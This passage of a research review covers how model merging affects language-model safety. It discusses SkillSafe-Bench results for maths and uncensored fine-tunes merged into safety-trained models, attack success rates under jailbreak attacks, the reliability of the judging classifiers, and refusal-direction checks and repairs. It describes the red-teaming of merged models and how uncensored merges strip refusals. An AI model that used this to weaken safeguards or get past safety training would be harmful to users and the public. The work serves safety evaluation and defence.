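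The same test would work on the merged graders. One could take whichever of the four levels the model gives the highest probability, instead of reading its reply. A score near 77% would mean that the model could still grade harm and that refusal had only changed the form of its answer. Both of those studies concern training in sequence, so they don't show that merging hides skills in the same way.

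To locate the lost skill, Choudhary and colleagues searched each model's 104 attention heads for the smallest set it needs to keep its performance. After averaging, 43% of the heads that only the grader had needed were still in the set, compared with 82% of those that only the refuser had needed. Under SLERP the figures were 67% and 71%. Since SLERP and averaging produce nearly the same model, much of the difference between their figures must come from the search. A merge that grades 0.6% of prompts correctly also has almost no grading performance for the search to preserve, so the heads that remain in the set are weak evidence about grading.

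The merges would score differently under the dataset's original method. Chen, Li and colleagues gave credit for answering harmless prompts and for refusing or responding cautiously to harmful ones, without asking models to name a harm level. A model that refuses could therefore do well if it told the two kinds of prompt apart. The merges can still make that coarser distinction on WildJailbreak, but at least in their replies, they have lost the ability to say whether a request is mildly or severely harmful, which a moderation system would need. A static refusal test would not detect this loss.

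A merged model doesn't always lose this kind of judgement. *Merging Improves Self-Critique Against Jailbreak Attacks* (2024) describes a merge of Mistral-7B with a model trained to criticise answers. When each model criticised and rewrote its own answers, 79% of attacks succeeded against the original Mistral and 21% against the merged model. Without self-critique, the rates were 91% and 88%, so merging helped mainly when the model criticised its own answers. Mistral is also seven times the size of the Gemma model, and larger models generally lose less in a merge.

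Choudhary and colleagues tested one small model and one pair of tasks, always merged at equal weight. They leave for future work a merge with task vectors scaled to equal length, as in Lee and colleagues' Qwen merges. For this pair, scaling would mean shrinking the refusal model's task vector to between a fifth and a quarter of its length, which might also remove many of the refusals. If the merged model still failed at grading after that, the difference in length could not be the main cause of the failure.

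## Maths skills added to safety-trained models

Hammoud and colleagues, LED-Merging and MergeBench all used static refusal tests. SkillSafe-Bench, a benchmark from August 2026, tests each merged model both this way and under attack. Some models that looked equally safe in the static test differed widely under attack. However, most of the weakness in the maths merges was already present in the unmerged models.

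### 120 merges, one added skill at a time

The researchers started from safety-trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They merged each one with either a maths specialist, which they trained themselves with a LoRA adapter, or an uncensored fine-tune, whose makers had removed most of its refusals. They used task arithmetic, linear merging, TIES and DARE-TIES, each with merge coefficients of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, for a total of 120 merges.

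Each merge has only one task vector, so task arithmetic with a coefficient of 1 returns the specialist. The results confirm this, as the uncensored Qwen model complied with 61% of harmful requests and the full-strength merge complied with 60%. There is no second specialist to cause interference, but the merges risk weakening the base model's safety training. The experiment is close to a test of applying a fine-tune at partial strength.

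### Two judges that must agree

An answer counts as a successful attack only if two classifiers, the one published with HarmBench and Meta's Llama Guard 3, both label it harmful. This rule guards against false alarms, but the resulting attack success rate can't exceed the lower of the two classifiers' individual rates.

The researchers compared the verdicts with human labels on 100 answers, using Cohen's kappa. If two raters agree on a share $p_o$ of the answers and would agree on a share $p_e$ by chance, then

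$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e},$$

which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The two-judge rule scored 0.66. Llama Guard scored 0.42 alone and the HarmBench classifier 0.78, so on this sample the HarmBench classifier would have matched people better without a partner.

An independent check suggests that requiring both classifiers to agree misses many harmful answers. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran both classifiers on 1,040 answers that one of the researchers had labelled by hand, 48 of them as successful attacks. Llama Guard missed 3 of the 48 and wrongly flagged 20 other answers, while the HarmBench classifier missed 21 and wrongly flagged 6. The combined rule would therefore have missed between 21 and 24 of the attacks.

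The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of 26 successful attacks on Llama 3 but only 5 of 22 on Llama 2, mostly because it did not flag Llama 3's answers to requests for misinformation. A difference of a few points between two models in SkillSafe-Bench could therefore come from the judges' errors.

### Static refusal tests

The static test uses HarmBench's 400 text requests. The table gives the attack success rate, in percent, for merges by task arithmetic.

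| Merge coefficient | 0 (unmerged) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen + maths | 19.5 | 17.5 | 11.7 | 10.0 | 9.8 | 10.7 |
| Llama + maths | 17.0 | 7.5 | 7.0 | 7.7 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Mistral + maths | 48.3 | 51.5 | 62.0 | 65.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 |
| Qwen + uncensored | 19.5 | 26.8 | 32.5 | 46.0 | 58.0 | 60.3 |
| Llama + uncensored | 17.0 | 18.2 | 24.7 | 30.7 | 38.0 | 53.0 |
| Mistral + uncensored | 48.3 | 50.7 | 57.8 | 59.0 | 62.7 | 65.2 |

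The uncensored fine-tune made all three models less safe, and more so at higher coefficients. The maths update seems to have made Qwen and Llama safer but Mistral less safe. On Mistral, the full maths update reduced safety as much as the full uncensored one, although it wasn't designed to affect refusals.

Much of the apparent improvement on Qwen and Llama is an artefact of scoring. A quarter of the 400 requests are for copyrighted text. For these, *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) has a separate check that compares the answer with the protected text to see whether the model reproduced it. SkillSafe-Bench instead used the two classifiers, which can mark an answer as harmful even when the model tries to reproduce the text but gets it wrong. When the researchers used HarmBench's check to rescore copyright answers from unmerged models and maths merges, none counted as reproducing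 the text, although the two classifiers had marked 21% of them as harmful. The maths merges scored better mainly because the classifiers wrongly marked fewer of their copyright answers.

*SafeMERGE* reports the opposite result for nearly the same models. In its tests, fine-tuning on school maths raised the rate of harmful answers on DirectHarm, another static list of requests, from 11.3% to 28.3% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 14.2% to 22.1% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both studies trained adapters on maths problems, but they used different datasets, and *SafeMERGE* used Llama Guard 3 as its only judge for these figures. The conflicting results make it unwise to conclude from SkillSafe-Bench that maths training protects refusals.

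The four merging methods never differed by more than 3.5 percentage points at the same setting. Small differences are expected with a single task vector, because TIES has no sign conflicts to resolve and DARE-TIES only adds noise. If linear merging means the usual weighted average of the base and the specialist, it is algebraically the same as task arithmetic here, yet the two differed by up to 2.6 points. Most of the variation between methods may therefore be noise. The experiment also can't show whether the choice of method would matter with several specialists.

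### The same merges under attack

In the main attack test, the researchers picked 50 of the 400 requests at random and ran one published attack against each model. The table compares the static rate on those 50 requests with the rate under attack, both in percent and for task arithmetic.

| | Qwen: static | Attack | Llama: static | Attack | Mistral: static | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
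| Unmerged | 24 | 48 | 20 | 22 | 50 | 50 |
| Maths, 0.2 | 24 | 38 | 8 | 6 | 54 | 58 |
| Maths, 0.6 | 10 | 28 | 6 | 12 | 64 | 54 |
| Maths, 1 | 12 | 36 | 4 | 10 | 58 | 56 |
| Uncensored, 0.2 | 30 | 40 | 24 | 30 | 52 | 66 |
| Uncensored, 0.6 | 52 | 54 | 30 | 34 | 58 | 68 |
| Uncensored, 1 | 66 | 58 | 42 | 34 | 68 | 60 |

At a coefficient of 0.6, the maths merges of Qwen and Llama look about equally safe in the static test, where they comply with 10% and 6% of requests. Under attack, they comply with 28% and 12%. Over the three coefficients, Qwen's maths merges average 34% under attack and Llama's 9%. Each individual rate is uncertain, since 28% of 50 requests has a 95% interval from 17% to 42%. But the difference between Qwen's static and attacked rates isn't just sampling noise. At 0.6, every verdict that changed went from safe to harmful. The average difference for Qwen's maths merges also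 grew from 17 to 25 points when the researchers left out the copyright requests.

The researchers had decided in advance to report a general gap between the two kinds of test only if it averaged more than 15 points across all the models. The average fell short because Llama and Mistral showed almost no gap, so they reported instead that a static score does not predict how well a model withstands attack.

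This is a good reason to test merged models under attack, but it shows little about what merging did to them. Measuring that requires comparing each merged model with the same model before the merge. Unmerged Qwen already complied with 48% of requests under attack, more than any of its maths merges, and its gap of 24 points was at least as large as theirs. The maths merges therefore inherited their weakness from the unmerged model, which the researchers also include in their average gap of 20 points for Qwen. The lower compliance rates after merging aren't good evidence that merging helped, and the researchers attribute them mostly to the copyright artefact and noise.

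By contrast, the uncensored merges at 0.6 raised the rate under attack by 6 points for Qwen, 12 for Llama and 18 for Mistral. Qwen's increase amounts to only 3 requests out of 50, so for Qwen the static test, where the rate rose from 24% to 52%, was the more sensitive measure of the merge's effect.

A merged model probably shares many of its base model's weak points, because both come from the same pretraining run. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to many small models and recorded which attacks got past it. Two models from the same pretraining run failed on almost the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984 between their failure rates. The correlation was 0.811 for models from separate runs on the same data. The study didn't test merged models.

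### Three more models and a second attack

The researchers repeated part of the experiment on Qwen2.5-14B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma-2-9B, with a coefficient of 0.6, and added a second type of attack.

| | Static (400 requests) | First attack | Second attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Qwen2.5-14B** | 8 | 20 | 54 |
| with maths | 14 | 10 | 70 |
| with uncensored | 28 | – | 70 |
| **Phi-4-mini** | 12 | 28 | 16 |
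| with maths | 14 | 32 | 14 |
| with uncensored | 42 | – | 72 |
| **Gemma-2-9B** | 2 | 0 | 64 |
| with maths | 2 | 4 | 60 |
| with uncensored | 14 | – | 58 |

Gemma was the safest of the six models in the static test but one of the weakest under the second attack, before and after merging. The smaller Qwen model from the main experiment behaved similarly, at 76% before the maths merge and 70% after it, while Llama stayed robust.

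The larger Qwen may be an exception to the pattern of inheritance. Adding maths raised its rate under the second attack from 54% to 70%, but the increase is only 8 requests out of 50, and its rate under the first attack fell by 10 points. Merging most clearly damaged Phi-4-mini, where the uncensored fine-tune raised the rate from 16% to 72%. Gemma and both Qwen models were already much less resistant to this attack before merging.

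A model's apparent robustness also depends on the attack. Gemma looks far more robust than Phi-4-mini under the first attack and far less robust under the second. Even among models trained on identical data, Chang and colleagues found that the attack that worked best on one model also worked best on a model from another pretraining run in only 27% of pairs. A low success rate under one attack therefore doesn't establish that a merged model is safe, so the researchers treat their own rates as lower bounds.

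### Checking a task vector before the merge

SkillSafe-Bench comes with a proposed check that needs only the weights. In each layer, the researchers estimate a small set of directions tied to refusal, by comparing the base model with a public uncensored copy. They then measure how much of a new task vector lies along those directions. If $P$ stands for projection onto them, the overlap is

$$\text{overlap}(\tau)=\frac{\|P\tau\|^2}{\|\tau\|^2}.$$

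An update of length 5 with a component of length 3 along the refusal directions has an overlap of 9/25, or 0.36. The overlap was 0.99 for the uncensored fine-tunes in the main experiment and 0.001 for the maths specialists. Code, medicine, finance and law specialists for Qwen also scored about 0.001. A random update would score about the number of refusal directions divided by the number of outputs in the layer, which is also around 0.001 for eight directions and several thousand outputs. By this measure, these skills are no more related to refusal than a random update is.

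The uncensored models score high partly because the directions came from the same kind of edit. For a better test, the researchers ran the check on six other public uncensored models based on Qwen. Five of them complied with 42% to 68% of harmful requests, but their overlaps ranged from 0.001 to 0.99, and two of the five scored no higher than an ordinary maths specialist. Merging one of these two into Qwen raised the static attack success rate from 20% to 47% and the rate under attack from 48% to 62%.

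The check also misses harmless-looking fine-tunes that weaken safety by accident. An adapter trained on the ordinary Alpaca instructions had an overlap of only 0.034 but raised Qwen's static rate from 20% to 28%. The largest such miss was in the main experiment, where Mistral's maths specialist had an overlap of 0.0012 and merging it in raised the attack success rate by about 17 points.

Squaring discards the sign of the change, so an update that strengthens refusal could have the same overlap as one that weakens it. *SafeMERGE* uses a similar projection but interprets it in the opposite way, and neither interpretation can be right in general. *SafeMERGE* takes its directions from everything that alignment training changed, and treats a layer as unsafe when the fine-tuned update overlaps too little with them.

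Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, question whether separate safety directions exist. They worked with five Llama and Qwen models and, like *SafeMERGE*, took their directions from alignment training, or from training on safe answers alone. Updates from maths training and from harmful training lay along these directions to the same extent. In most comparisons with alignment training, the maths and harmful updates resembled each other more than either resembled the alignment update. The SkillSafe-Bench results don't contradict this, because they show only that the check can recognise the trace of one narrow edit, not that it can recognise a threat to safety.

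### Removing the overlap

The researchers also turned the check into a repair, SubSafe-Merge, which deletes the overlapping part of each task vector before merging:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}=\theta_0+\sum_i\lambda_i\,(\tau_i-P\tau_i).$$

On the uncensored merges at a coefficient of 0.6, the repair returned the static rate to the unmerged model's level, from 46% to 18% for Qwen, 31% to 18% for Llama and 59% to 48% for Mistral. Under the first attack, the rate fell from 54% to 36% for Qwen and from 34% to 16% for Llama, but only from 68% to 66% for Mistral. Under the second attack, Qwen stayed at 76%, the same as its unmerged rate, so the repair did not remove the weakness inherited from the unmerged model.

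With an overlap of 0.993, deleting the overlapping part leaves about 8% of the update's length, since $\sqrt{0.007}\approx 0.08$. At a coefficient of 0.6, the repaired merge is the base model plus about 5% of the uncensored update, so it unsurprisingly behaves like the base model. Leaving the uncensored model out would have achieved much the same. It would be more useful to merge in a model that has both a valuable new skill and weakened refusals, then measure whether the skill survives the repair. The closest result comes from a different uncensored model, with an overlap of 0.32, for which the repair lowered the static rate only from 62% to 42%.

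Ponkshe and colleagues applied a similar deletion to weight updates from training on maths data mixed with 20% harmful examples. Harmful answers and maths accuracy fell together, so the deletion did not remove the harm selectively.

The researchers report that SubSafe-Merge and *SafeMERGE* performed about equally, but they didn't test *SafeMERGE* as published. Their version deletes a layer's whole update if its overlap is too high. The published method takes layers whose similarity is too low and blends them with layers from a safety-trained model.

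### Maths ability and refusals

The uncensored merges barely affected maths ability. Qwen scored 80% on GSM8K both before and after the merge, while its static attack success rate more than doubled. A developer who tracked only maths would not have noticed that the models were refusing less often. The repair left Qwen at 80% and Mistral at 49%, while Llama went from 69% to 71%. These scores cover maths the models already knew and don't measure how well a newly added skill survives.

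In *SafeMERGE*, maths fine-tuning raised GSM8K scores from 73.8 to 78.2 for Llama and from 54.6 to 77.0 for Qwen, but made both models less safe. Qwen's gain may partly reflect learning the expected answer format, since the original model scored 80 in SkillSafe-Bench, where the prompt included five worked examples. Blending the flagged layers with those of a safety-trained copy kept the maths gains, with scores of 78.5 for Llama and 78.4 for Qwen. It also lowered the rates of harmful answers on DirectHarm to 8.8% and 10.1%, below those of the original models. A merged model can evidently retain both skill and safety when one of its source models is safety-trained. However, DirectHarm is a static list, so these rates don't show how well the repaired models would resist attacks.
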